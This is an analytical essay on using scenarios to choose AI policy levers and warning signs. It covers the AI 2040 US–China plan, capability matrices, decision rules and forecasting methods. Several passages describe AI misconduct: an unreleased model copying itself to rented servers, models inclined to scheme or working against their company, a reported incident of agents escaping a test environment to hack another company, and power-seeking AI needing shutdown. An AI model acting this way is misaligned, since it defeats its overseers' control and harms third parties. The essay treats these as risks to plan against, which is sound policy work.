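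The plan also has to allow for the agreement failing, since the world will have built many more chips by then. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times more computing power makes AI research about three times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times faster. Going from automated research to superintelligence might then take about five weeks after the deal collapsed, if it would have taken a year when the deal began. The team therefore wants both countries to be able to destroy the new data centres remotely. As a cruder safeguard, each country would build some of them within the other's reach, America in Mongolia and China in Canada.

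A reader who traces these steps backwards finds levers for people who will never negotiate with China. Rodriguez and Cox list several that Kokotajlo recommends. Engineers could build the verification devices, auditing tools that protect privacy, and equipment that limits existing data centres to serving customers. Governments could track chips, protect whistleblowers, and hire people who understand AI. They could also limit how much computing power companies use for research, for example by reserving 80% for customers. The limit on research computing affects the speed of AI development most directly, and a government could impose it without a treaty.

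### Objections and replies

Critics mostly accept that *AI 2040* is unusually detailed about technology but object to its politics. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy requires. An American president cannot quickly reorganise an industry alone. Congress controls the money, courts protect private property, and the Senate must approve formal treaties. China can direct its companies more easily, but it is badly suited to the openness that Plan A demands. In Friedman's view, the plan treats each country as if it had the strengths of both.

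The AI Futures Project considers Plan A unlikely. Friedman notes that the project gave it odds of 3–15%, and Rodriguez and Cox report 5–20% for it or something like it. The project also puts the chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Even at odds of 15%, the chance that somebody adopts the plan and it stays in good shape for a decade is therefore only about 8%. Alexander says that Kokotajlo offers the plan partly as a minimum standard for judging what politicians propose.

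This is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but it doesn't answer the objection. The scenario tests what would happen after a president chose Plan A, with much less about what would have to be in place for a president to choose it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared the deal to Nixon's opening to China and thought only a right-wing president could make it. Someone looking for levers could start from that suggestion and work backwards from the election to find which politicians, voters and laws would make the choice possible.

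Friedman's other main objection is to the bargain itself. Both governments may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies published research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If America kept a decisive advantage, Beijing would see the agreement as containment. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but they don't make the terms acceptable.

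Alexander says China would gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. As for why America would agree, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that superintelligence would threaten the country that built it far more than nuclear weapons do, because it might escape control or help a president end democracy. He compares the deal to the wartime cooperation between America and the Soviet Union, which continued while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. A president who shares his fears might well accept a tie, but one who thinks companies can control their AI would mainly see it as giving away a lead. The deal therefore depends on how convincing the evidence of danger is by 2028.

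Countries would still have to keep an agreement after signing it. One commenter in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that each country would always gain power from AI slightly stronger than the treaty allowed. If both thought AI very dangerous, the commenter said, they would set a lower limit but still have a reason to break it. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating. The plan relies on making cheating visible and useless, and includes a study of a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises this part of the design but points out that verification only produces evidence, which a government still has to act on.

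*Plan A by AI 2040* notes that AI could eventually help to enforce the agreement, but would be least able to do so when the deal begins. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, adds that bargaining power settles disputed cases in the story. Governments ban a training method if enough powerful countries object to it, which leaves much of the agreement to be argued over later.

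The exposed data centres may make those quarrels more dangerous. Friedman fears that in a crisis, or after a false alarm, a government might seize or destroy them before its rival did. Kokotajlo considers the switches an optional fail-safe, but thinks that without them, each country might fire missiles at the other's data centres if the agreement broke down. Who is right depends on how leaders behave under pressure, and a game with separate American and Chinese players would test that better than another essay.

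### The missing takeover and a critic's scenario

A search for levers also has to cover options that nobody in the story considers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that no presidential candidate in *AI 2040* proposes a government takeover of the AI companies. He cited past nationalisations and the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry. He argued that if voters dislike AI companies and candidates compete to sound tough, a takeover is the simplest thing to promise. He also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

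Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several AI companies in a single country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them and leave one man in control. Plan A addresses this danger by spreading advanced AI across countries. That reduces the damage a takeover could do to the rest of the world, but the plan doesn't cover what happens to the deal if the American government seizes the country's AI companies in 2028. A takeover deserves its own scenario because China would then be negotiating with the owner of the most advanced AI, and the plan's protections against the abuse of power inside America would need rethinking.

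Another critic applied scenario scrutiny to the plan's attempt to slow improvements in AI methods. In a story he told in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training technique. Academics suspect that the technique makes models smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom are busy with complaints about a data centre that harms fish. By the time it contacts India, companies elsewhere have probably copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme, but the president has other crises to deal with. The critic concluded that regulators could slow such progress by at most half.

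He would prefer to destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. He thinks that if the pause then failed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced models again. The AI Futures Project's side replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much greater advantage in a world where everyone else had given up their chips. The critic's story is short and somewhat comic, but it works as scrutiny because it shows who receives the evidence, who has to act on it and why they are late, and it points towards a lever that does not depend on regulators noticing each new technique.

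The plan assumes that companies will invest less in new methods if they have to publish them. According to another commenter, Romeo Dean, one of the plan's six authors, found it convincing that publication might instead attract researchers, as it does in universities. Dean agreed that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation. This makes the story about the overworked regulator more damaging, because the plan cannot rely on weaker incentives to invest if regulation fails.

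### Kokotajlo's later changes of mind

Less than a month after *AI 2040* appeared, Kokotajlo had revised some of its advice. He told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks that America should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. The public wants such rules whatever China does, and a country that already follows them is better placed to propose them to others. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he also argues that Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too.

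He also thought Richard Ngo, a critic of the plan, might be right that its emphasis on a race with China reinforces a harmful idea. The team had adopted that emphasis because it matched how people in Washington already thought. Ngo would rather say there is no race to win, because the winner would lose control of its AI. If that argument persuaded a president, it would also ease the bargaining problem, because a lead would no longer seem worth protecting.

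Events changed Kokotajlo's odds as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By early August, he had raised his odds for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered those for Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%. A petition from 1,000 employees of AI companies also encouraged him. It said governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate with each other to do so.

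If he is right about domestic regulation, the uneventful 2027 in *AI 2040* is the part that most needs rewriting. Congress passes a transparency law that year, but it barely affects the race. Congress could limit the computing power that companies may use for research without waiting for Beijing, and this would affect the race immediately.

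## Testing levers across many scenarios

In *AI 2027*, protecting OpenBrain's models against theft looks like a strong lever, because a stolen model keeps China close behind. In Open Frontier, one of the British government's five scenarios, anyone can download models about as good as the private ones, so the same protection achieves little. Someone who has found a lever by working backwards through one scenario therefore has to ask what it would do in others. A *robust lever* helps in many different scenarios without causing serious harm.

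### Britain's pandemic plans

The spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms was only one reason Britain's influenza plans failed. According to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, the government's risk assessments before 2020 contained only two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, one was an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people, and the other was an outbreak of some other new disease that made 2,000 people ill and killed 200.

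Each scenario led planners to different levers. In the small-outbreak scenario, they assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the spread. In the influenza scenario, they took mass illness and death as given and planned how to cope with them. Neither scenario gave them a reason to prepare pandemic-scale testing, tracing and isolation, which Britain needed in 2020.

The planners had most of the information they needed to write a better scenario. They based the small outbreak on SARS, a coronavirus that rarely spread unnoticed. But according to Hallett, infection without symptoms had been widespread in every influenza pandemic since 1918. A scenario in which a coronavirus spread as widely as influenza, often without symptoms, would have been close to Covid-19.

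Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible unit in the Cabinet Office, told the inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. This objection is serious because every extra scenario takes staff time. Hallett accepts that no government can foresee everything, but considers the missing scenario a fundamental error because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. She recommends assessing a range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

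UKHSA, the government's health security agency, has since published its first assessment of health risks, which includes a novel coronavirus pandemic but still illustrates each risk with a "reasonable worst-case scenario". Adding the last disaster to the list helps if something similar happens again, but a department also needs to know whether its levers would work against a disease unlike influenza or COVID-19.

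### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a way to test options against far more futures than anyone could write out. Most planning methods ask people to agree on how likely each future is, then calculate the best option. Robust decision making starts with the options and looks for the futures in which they fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its purpose as better decisions rather than better predictions. A typical study goes like this:

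1. The people involved list their goals, their options and the uncertainties, and analysts build a computer model that connects them.
2. The computer runs each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain factors.
3. The analysts look for the conditions that separate the futures where an option meets its goals from those where it fails.
4. Everyone compares the options, designs new ones that avoid the failures, and repeats the test.

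In an early application, RAND researchers compared four climate policies: no action, a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a tax combined with subsidies. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They selected 1,611 widely differing futures, all of which reproduced the world's economic history from 1950 to 2000. For each future, they calculated every policy's *regret*, which is how much worse it did than the policy that did best in that future.

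The tax alone did best when climate change did little damage and businesses readily adopted new technology. In most other futures, the combination did best, and where it didn't, it was only slightly worse, whereas the tax alone could do much worse. People who disagreed about how bad climate change would be could therefore still agree on the combination, unless they were confident that damage would be low and businesses would readily adopt new technology. The researchers then had a computer search for futures that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none.

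The method also helps planners decide what to do first. Lempert (2016) describes a water-planning study in which analysts drew on hundreds of options, tested strategies in 24,000 futures and judged them on 26 measures. They found which actions belonged to the best plan in most futures, which in some and which in only a few. A water agency could start with the first group and hold back the others until it had evidence that it needed them.

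Analysts define robustness in several ways, and these can favour different options. A cautious planner might choose the option with the best worst case, or the one with the smallest maximum regret. Lempert and his colleagues more often count the futures in which an option does acceptably well. An option can score well on that count and still fail in a few futures, so the planner also has to check how bad those failures are.

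Water planners can simulate a river because they know a good deal about how water flows. Nobody has a comparable model of how governments, companies and AI systems would react to each other, so anyone testing AI levers this way has to replace most of the simulation with human judgement about written scenarios.

### The capability matrix

Mengesha and colleagues do this for governments facing an AI crisis. They describe each capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "deployment", for instance, means a government can cut off an AI system already in use. Raters assess each of the 65 pairs in every scenario in a library of about 28 deliberately varied crises.

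A rater first answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater skips the remaining questions.
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

A "no" to the second question doesn't count against a capability. It means that the government has to build it before the crisis.

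The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3. A 1 for effectiveness means the outcome would be the same without the capability, and a 3 means the capability changes the course of the crisis. A 1 for side effects means the capability requires only money and effort, and a 3 means it does harm that lasts for years or harms people who were in little danger from the crisis itself.

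These scores depend on when the government acts. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented servers. Cutting off the servers might solve the problem on the first day and achieve nothing a month later. Raters therefore divide the scenario into moments and look for the earliest one when the need exists, a good-faith government would know it should act, and the action could still reach its target. They score the capability at that moment and write their reasons before the scores.

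### Decision rules

The finished table doesn't tell a government what to buy. For that it needs a decision rule, which counts the scenarios where a capability meets certain conditions. Mengesha and colleagues propose five:

| Rule | A scenario counts if the capability |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
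| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case insurance | helps at least partly and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

The paper also gives a looser version of the last rule that includes global catastrophes short of that.

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Each cell gives the lever's effectiveness, then its side effects. A dash means the lever doesn't apply.

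| Lever | AI copies itself to rented servers | Criminals attack hospitals with a commercial AI | Terrorists make a virus with AI's help | A president uses AI to stay in power | No-regret | Decisive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis team of officials and AI companies | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Legal power to shut AI systems down | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | – | 1, 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
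| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | – | – | 3, 1 | – | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The crisis team ranks first under the no-regret rule because it helps a little in three scenarios, but last under the decisive-only rule because it never decides an outcome by itself. Someone who expects to rely mainly on other levers might want the team to coordinate them, while someone who can choose only one would probably pick the shutdown power.

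The no-regret rule is less safe than its name suggests. In the last scenario, the president does severe harm by using the shutdown power against his opponents' systems, but the rule only leaves that scenario out of the count. A harmless lever that helped in two scenarios would get the same score. A reader should therefore list the scenarios in which a lever does severe harm alongside the number in which it helps. Raters could also miss this harm if they imagined only how a good-faith government would use the power.

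### The pilot

Mengesha and colleagues treat the pilot's ranking as tentative, because their own team did the rating and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. With 28 scenarios, the full table would have 1,820 cells, each with up to five judgements, so expert time is the main obstacle. They also tried language models as raters, but say someone would have to check the models against experts before relying on them.

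Two kinds of coordination (mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries) ranked at or near the top under most rules. But under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use came first, at 32%.

The team suggests that if most rules keep giving similar rankings, a government could act before it has settled how much risk to accept. But the rules are not independent, because four of the five accept partial help, which favours anything slightly useful in many crises. The ranking changed most under the fifth, which does not. The agreement therefore supports setting up coordination early more than it supports putting coordination ahead of containment.

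Early coordination also takes few resources. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking whether officials have working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators. They cite research by the British think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, when they already needed them.

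The ratings also suggest that governments could not improvise much of what they would need. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could put together in time was 62% for loss of control over AI and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks and cyberattacks, at 38% and 36%, probably because existing institutions deal with these. The raters had to guess how well governments would do things they have never done, so the order of the four threats is more reliable than the percentages.

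In one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", no rated capability was indispensable. The method covers responses to an acute crisis, so it may undervalue levers that work years earlier, such as developing the equipment to verify a pause. Someone testing those levers could use the same scales but would have to rate the levers at an earlier point in the scenario.

### Whether likelier scenarios should count for more

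All five rules give equal weight to every scenario they include. One objection is that money is limited, and a lever for a likely crisis is worth more than an equally good lever for an unlikely one. If planners knew the probability of each scenario, they could multiply a lever's benefit in each scenario by that scenario's probability, add up the results and choose the lever with the highest total. Even rough probabilities contain some information. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power and investment are real evidence about the pace of AI, though they put little trust in forecasts of particular years.

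Leaving out probabilities doesn't make the count neutral either. If the writer of the invented table adds two more virus scenarios in which only the DNA checks and the crisis team help, the checks overtake the shutdown power by three scenarios to two under the no-regret rule. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios acts as hidden weights, as it did in the American planning scenarios that mostly concerned terrorism.

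They still prefer not to add explicit weights, because forecasts of advanced AI differ so widely and planners can use a low estimate to dismiss a danger. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. Hallett also wants likelihood to count for less. The government's estimate of a 3% yearly chance of an influenza pandemic was reasonable, since there had been three in the 20th century, but it didn't cover other diseases. An estimate for a new kind of event is even harder to defend, and a policy's opponents can attack the estimate instead of the policy itself.

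Planners can avoid much of this argument by asking which probabilities would change their choice. The climate researchers mapped which policy was better for each combination of beliefs about climate damage and technology adoption. In the original invented table, DNA checks rank above the shutdown power under the no-regret rule only if the virus scenario is more likely than the server and hospital scenarios combined. Experts can debate that comparison without agreeing on exact figures, and if no plausible probabilities would change the ranking, they don't need to debate the probabilities.

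Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the question of when advanced AI will arrive. They consider some investments, such as technical experts in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination, worthwhile whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if it arrives soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on it arriving later. This sorting is a sensible start, but they argue for it in general terms and do not test each investment in detailed scenarios. They also warn that many preparations would not be ready under the shortest timelines. For example, an evaluation centre that takes five years to build would not help in a scenario that ends after two years.

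### Levers for a single severe scenario

Some levers help in very few scenarios but are still worth funding, like a fire extinguisher in a house that will probably never burn. Suppose the equipment and staff needed to cut a runaway AI off from rented servers cost £20 million a year and would prevent £50 billion of damage in the one scenario where they matter. They are worth the money if the yearly chance of that scenario is above 1 in 2,500, because £20 million is one 2,500th of £50 billion. An official only needs to judge whether the chance is higher than that, not estimate it exactly.

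This calculation is easy to abuse. If someone puts the damage at £50 trillion, a chance of 1 in 2.5 million is enough to justify the spending, and nobody can tell whether the real chance is above or below that. Sarma and colleagues warn that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, while the downsides, such as research that never happens, are hard to see. A large imagined loss is therefore not enough to justify a lever for one severe scenario. The lever should also do something that no broader lever could, be something the government couldn't improvise once the crisis starts, and do little harm in the other scenarios. A shutdown power may not meet the last condition, because a president could abuse it.

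In the pilot, the capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were all forms of containment, covering computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government could look into these four even if it cannot prepare for everything. But in some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. A government that buys the equipment to cut off a runaway AI may waste its £20 million a year if it has nobody who can detect the AI or order the cut-off. It should work out the cost of the smallest set of levers that would work together, then decide whether to pay for all of them.

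## Choosing warning signs

Most levers, such as the equipment for cutting off a runaway AI, work only if somebody notices in time which scenario is unfolding.

### What an outsider would see

To find warning signs, the reader starts at the same branch points used to find levers and asks what an outsider would see shortly before each one. In *AI 2027*, a journalist or foreign official would know only what OpenBrain sells, what it builds and what its staff leak.

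Here are four candidates for the period before the committee decides about Agent-4. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Candidate sign | Who could see it | How long before the decision | Would it also appear in a tamer future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices rise 30% in a year | Anyone | About a year | Often |
| OpenBrain keeps its best model for its own research | Customers and competitors, if they notice that releases have slowed | Months | Sometimes, for example if the model costs too much to run |
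| AI makes OpenBrain's research three times faster | Staff, and auditors if the company lets them in | Months | Seldom |
| A leaked memo warns that the model may be working against the company | Anyone who reads the news | Weeks | Seldom |

The earliest public sign is weak evidence because it would appear in almost any future where AI sells well. The better evidence is either inside the company or arrives when the committee has only weeks left. A reader can add the signs that assumption-based planning attaches to each load-bearing assumption, then test the whole list.

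### Five tests

A good warning sign has five properties:

- Observable. People who disagree about AI should still agree on whether the sign has appeared. "AI can do serious software work" fails this test. "A model completes 16 of 20 unfamiliar three-week software projects without help" passes.
- Early. The lead time has to be longer than the reaction takes. Equipment to verify a pause takes one to two years to develop, so a memo that leaks a few weeks before the decision is no use as a signal to start.
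- Diagnostic. The sign should be much more probable in one scenario than in its rivals.
- Hard to game. A company can train a model for a well-known test, and a government can hide a data centre. Either can also make the sign appear or disappear by changing how it measures.
- Watched. Some particular person or organisation needs the access, the money and the duty to look. They also need to look often enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

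### The arithmetic of diagnostic value

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research will soon be largely automated, then learns that AI systems now run most of the experiments at a leading company. The reader judges that this warning sign had an 80% chance of appearing if automation is coming soon and a 20% chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, automation comes soon in 300, and the sign appears in 240 of those. It also appears in 140 of the other 700. Automation therefore comes soon in 240 of the 380 futures with the sign, which raises the reader's estimate from 30% to about 63%.

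Now suppose an AI system proves a famous mathematical conjecture. This is much more striking, but it might have a probability of 0.9 with fast automation and 0.7 without. It would appear in 270 of the 300 fast futures and 490 of the 700 others, so seeing it raises the estimated probability of fast automation only from 30% to 270 out of 760, or about 36%.

Both calculations apply Bayes' rule:

P(fast | sign) = P(sign | fast) × P(fast) ÷ [P(sign | fast) × P(fast) + P(sign | not fast) × P(not fast)]

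A sign's diagnostic value is the ratio of its two probabilities, which is 4 for the experiments and about 1.3 for the conjecture. But a third invented sign shows that a high ratio is not enough.

| Sign | Probability if automation is fast | Probability if not | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it doesn't | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems run most experiments at a leading company | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% | 10% | 25 points |
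| An AI system proves a famous conjecture | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% | 13% | 8 points |
| A leading company dismisses most of its researchers | 0.1 | 0.01 | 81% | 28% | 4 points |

The dismissals have a diagnostic value of 10, but they would happen in only 37 of the 1,000 futures, so somebody who watched only for them would probably learn very little. The reader would learn more from the absence of the conjecture, because they expected to see it.

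People tend to think hard about how well a sign fits the scenario they fear and much less about how often it would appear in other scenarios. If AI systems would run most experiments in 40% of the slower futures instead of 20%, the same news raises the estimate to only 46%. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and skilled forecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests. Someone who underestimates progress in this way will mistake ordinary progress for a sign of an unusually fast future.

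Signs can also overlap. Two independent signs, each with a diagnostic value of 4, would together raise the estimate from 30% to 87%. But if the two signs are scores on programming tests that the same training improves, the second adds almost nothing to the first.

Finally, a warning sign can distinguish only between particular scenarios. For instance, evidence that research had sped up threefold wouldn't show whether people could control the result.

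### Turning a story into questions

Lifland's workshop, described in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, used a simple way to find out which part of a story matters. The organisers asked each participant to read someone else's five-stage scenario and give their median date for superintelligence if they saw the scenario come true through a given stage. They also asked for the chances of human disempowerment and of a good future under the same condition.

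Suppose a reader's median forecast is 2040, and it would stay there if the scenario's first stage came true but drop to 2031 if the second did too. The second stage must then contain something the reader would treat as a warning sign, and the reader can find it by checking the events one at a time. If the date hardly moves until the last stage, the scenario contains no early warning sign for that reader.

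The workshop did not produce a tested set of warning signs. Instead, the Harvard student group forecast scores on AI tests, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best models matched human experts on a hard version of GPQA by early 2026, so the test could no longer measure much further progress.

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, held AI Pathways, a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists. The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030, which varied in how suddenly AI advances and whether companies and countries cooperate. With the specialists, they listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, ranked them, and matched the top 20 or so with possible policies. They then wrote forecasting questions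 about how likely a policy was if some development occurred, and about how likely a later development was with and without the policy.

The participants gave a 10% chance that America would restrict the computing power used to train AI by 2025, but 30% if a "moderate catastrophe" happened first. They gave a 90% chance by default that AI systems would soon improve their own supporting software, but 67% if the government stopped models from calling themselves through their public interface. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and Metaculus warns against treating the figures as authoritative.

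The jump from 10% to 30% suggests when a lever might become available, which is useful to someone with a policy ready. It doesn't measure diagnostic value, because nobody estimated how much more likely a catastrophe was in one of the four scenarios than in the others. The definition of a moderate catastrophe would have made that difficult, since it required only that one senior official from any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council express concern in public as a result. The participants thought such a catastrophe was 80% likely by 2030, presumably because it could happen in almost any future.

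Some groups have used the same idea with less effort. In a separate project, also called AI Pathways, the Foresight Institute took milestones from two scenarios, had Metaculus publish them as questions, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute went further and measured how informative each sign was. Between May 2022 and October 2023, as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conditional Trees*, its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and catastrophic risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. The procedure was roughly this:

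1. The interviewee estimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.
2. The interviewee describes one path towards that outcome, naming events at three successive dates that would greatly change the estimate. Each event must be at least 10% likely.
3. For each event, the interviewee says how much the estimate would change.
4. The researchers turn the events into questions that leave no room for dispute about the answer.
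5. Eight superforecasters estimate how likely each event is and how much they would revise their own view of extinction if it did or didn't happen.

Step 4 takes the most care. For example, one interviewee suggested that AI systems might take over decisions about people's lives. The final question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done at least one of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

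The interviews produced 75 questions. To compare them, the researchers estimated what share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average. As in the last column of the table above, signs score highest when they are both likely and revealing. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

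| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI takes over decisions about people's lives, as defined above | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Best of the popular platform questions, on success in aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |

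Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty, so we shouldn't expect a single sign to resolve it. The ranking also doesn't account for lead time. Forecasters would learn a great deal from large-scale deaths, but a planner would want to know much earlier. Revenue is less informative but far more useful as a warning, because it is public and can rise years before any disaster.

The comparison relies on eight people who spent no more than a minute on each question and predicted how they would change their minds, which may differ from how they actually would. The platform questions were also a weak baseline, since people often choose popular questions because the events matter in themselves. The study still supports the cautious conclusion that asking experts what would change their minds produces better warning signs than picking whatever attracts attention. Asking experts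 this way takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews with one or two questions each. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, so forecasts from more people may eventually replace those from the original eight.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Institute also brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group learned most from questions about alignment, which means giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. The sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. One group's list of warning signs may therefore not persuade the other, which is a problem if the other group has to approve the response.

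Some signs also change the outcome they are meant to predict. In comments on the team's forum summary of *Conditional Trees* (2024), Will Aldred, who had written up the AI Pathways workshop, noted that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI took over decisions about people's lives, and wondered why they were so confident. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have doubted that such an event would provoke much of a response. When the Institute asked the worried group about incidents that killed many people or did great damage, the group expected the risk to fall afterwards. A scenario writer can avoid confusing the two effects by asking separately what an event reveals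 about AI and how people would respond to it.

### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) calls an advance in AI a canary if it makes many later advances possible. The name comes from the birds miners once took underground, which collapsed before the air became deadly to people. To find canaries, experts list the milestones on the way to some important event, then draw arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. A milestone is a canary if it has many outgoing arrows or if every route to a later milestone passes through it.

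Suppose the event is large-scale manipulation of voters by AI. Cremer and Whittlestone would start by asking people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. One answer might be that voters leave a conversation when they realise they are talking to a machine. Specialists in human and machine language would then work out which abilities a program needs to keep the conversation going, and the order in which those abilities are likely to appear. This is a sensible way to find early signs because it asks people only about obstacles they know from their own work.

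To illustrate the method for human-level AI, they used earlier interviews in which 25 experts from several disciplines had named the main limitations of machine learning. They drew the map of dependencies themselves, without the group discussion that the method calls for, and picked three canaries:

- an ability to represent the separate parts of a situation and combine them freely;
- a flexible memory that can update what it has stored;
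- an ability to reason about things it cannot see, such as other people's intentions.

Few people could say when, or whether, AI passed any of these. The map shows mathematical reasoning depending on the first. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the new model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Either developers had already reached the first canary without anyone raising an alarm, or mathematical reasoning didn't depend on it. The canaries were probably too abstract to count as observable, and each would need a measurement attached.

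Cremer and Whittlestone say the method still needs trials. They also point out that it assumes a delay between the canary and the development it warns of, and that a good map of the obstacles to advanced AI could help developers overcome them.

### RAND's indicators and its two triggers

Sarma and colleagues' RAND report, drafted mostly by language models under human direction, offers policymakers a list of indicators. The indicators are useful because each bears on a question experts disagree about.

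| Domain | What to monitor | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on tests of unfamiliar reasoning | Whether today's methods are enough |
| Automation of AI research | The share of tasks that AI does, and its part in finding new directions | Whether AI could greatly speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How far the economy lags behind AI's abilities |
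| Computing investment | The cost of training, and whether spending more still buys better models | Whether returns are diminishing |
| Sensitive capabilities | Security agencies' tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Whether AI can carry out dangerous operations or only describe them |

The report also gives two examples of reassessment triggers: AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, planners who assume that advanced AI is far off would have to revise that assumption.

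The software trigger may be close. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the longest horizons are about one working week and are doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon will reach two weeks around March 2027 and four weeks around the end of June. With the doubling time of about seven months that Sarma and colleagues had quoted, it would not reach four weeks until early 2028.

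The trigger's wording leaves out the success rate and the kind of project, and both matter. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR's researchers scored new tests of AI that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is therefore likely to complete longer software projects whether or not it can soon take over research, so this trigger does little to distinguish those two futures. A better sign might be the first AI-designed test that METR's staff decide to use.

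It's harder to say whether AI has passed the research trigger. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusions that AI was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration.

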